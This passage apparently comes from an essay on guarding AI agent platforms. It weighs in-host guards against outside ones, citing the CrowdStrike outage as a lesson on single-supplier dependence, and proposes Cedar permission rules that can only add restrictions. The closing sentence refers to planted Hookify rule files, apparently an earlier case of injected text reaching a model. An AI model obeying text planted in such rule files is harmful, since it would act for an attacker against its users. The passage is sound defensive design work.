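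The CrowdStrike failure supports the argument for giving less security software deep access to the machine. But it also shows the danger of many organisations relying on one supplier, because a single mistake reached all their computers at nearly the same time. Relying on a few built-in guards would create the same kind of dependence.

For most companies, the host's guard combined with some fixed rules the company sets itself is a better starting point than an outside guard. An outside guard makes sense for a specific gap, such as checking payments, if it receives only the calls it needs.

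Platforms could also make outside contributions safer by accepting rules as data instead of code. ContextForge already supports Cedar, a language for writing permission rules. A Cedar rule can permit or forbid an action, but it can't open a file or send a message, and it's much quicker for a reviewer to read than a program. The rule could still be wrong, so the platform should let outside rules add restrictions but not remove them. It should also keep free text in a rule away from the model, because the planted Hookify files were also rules.
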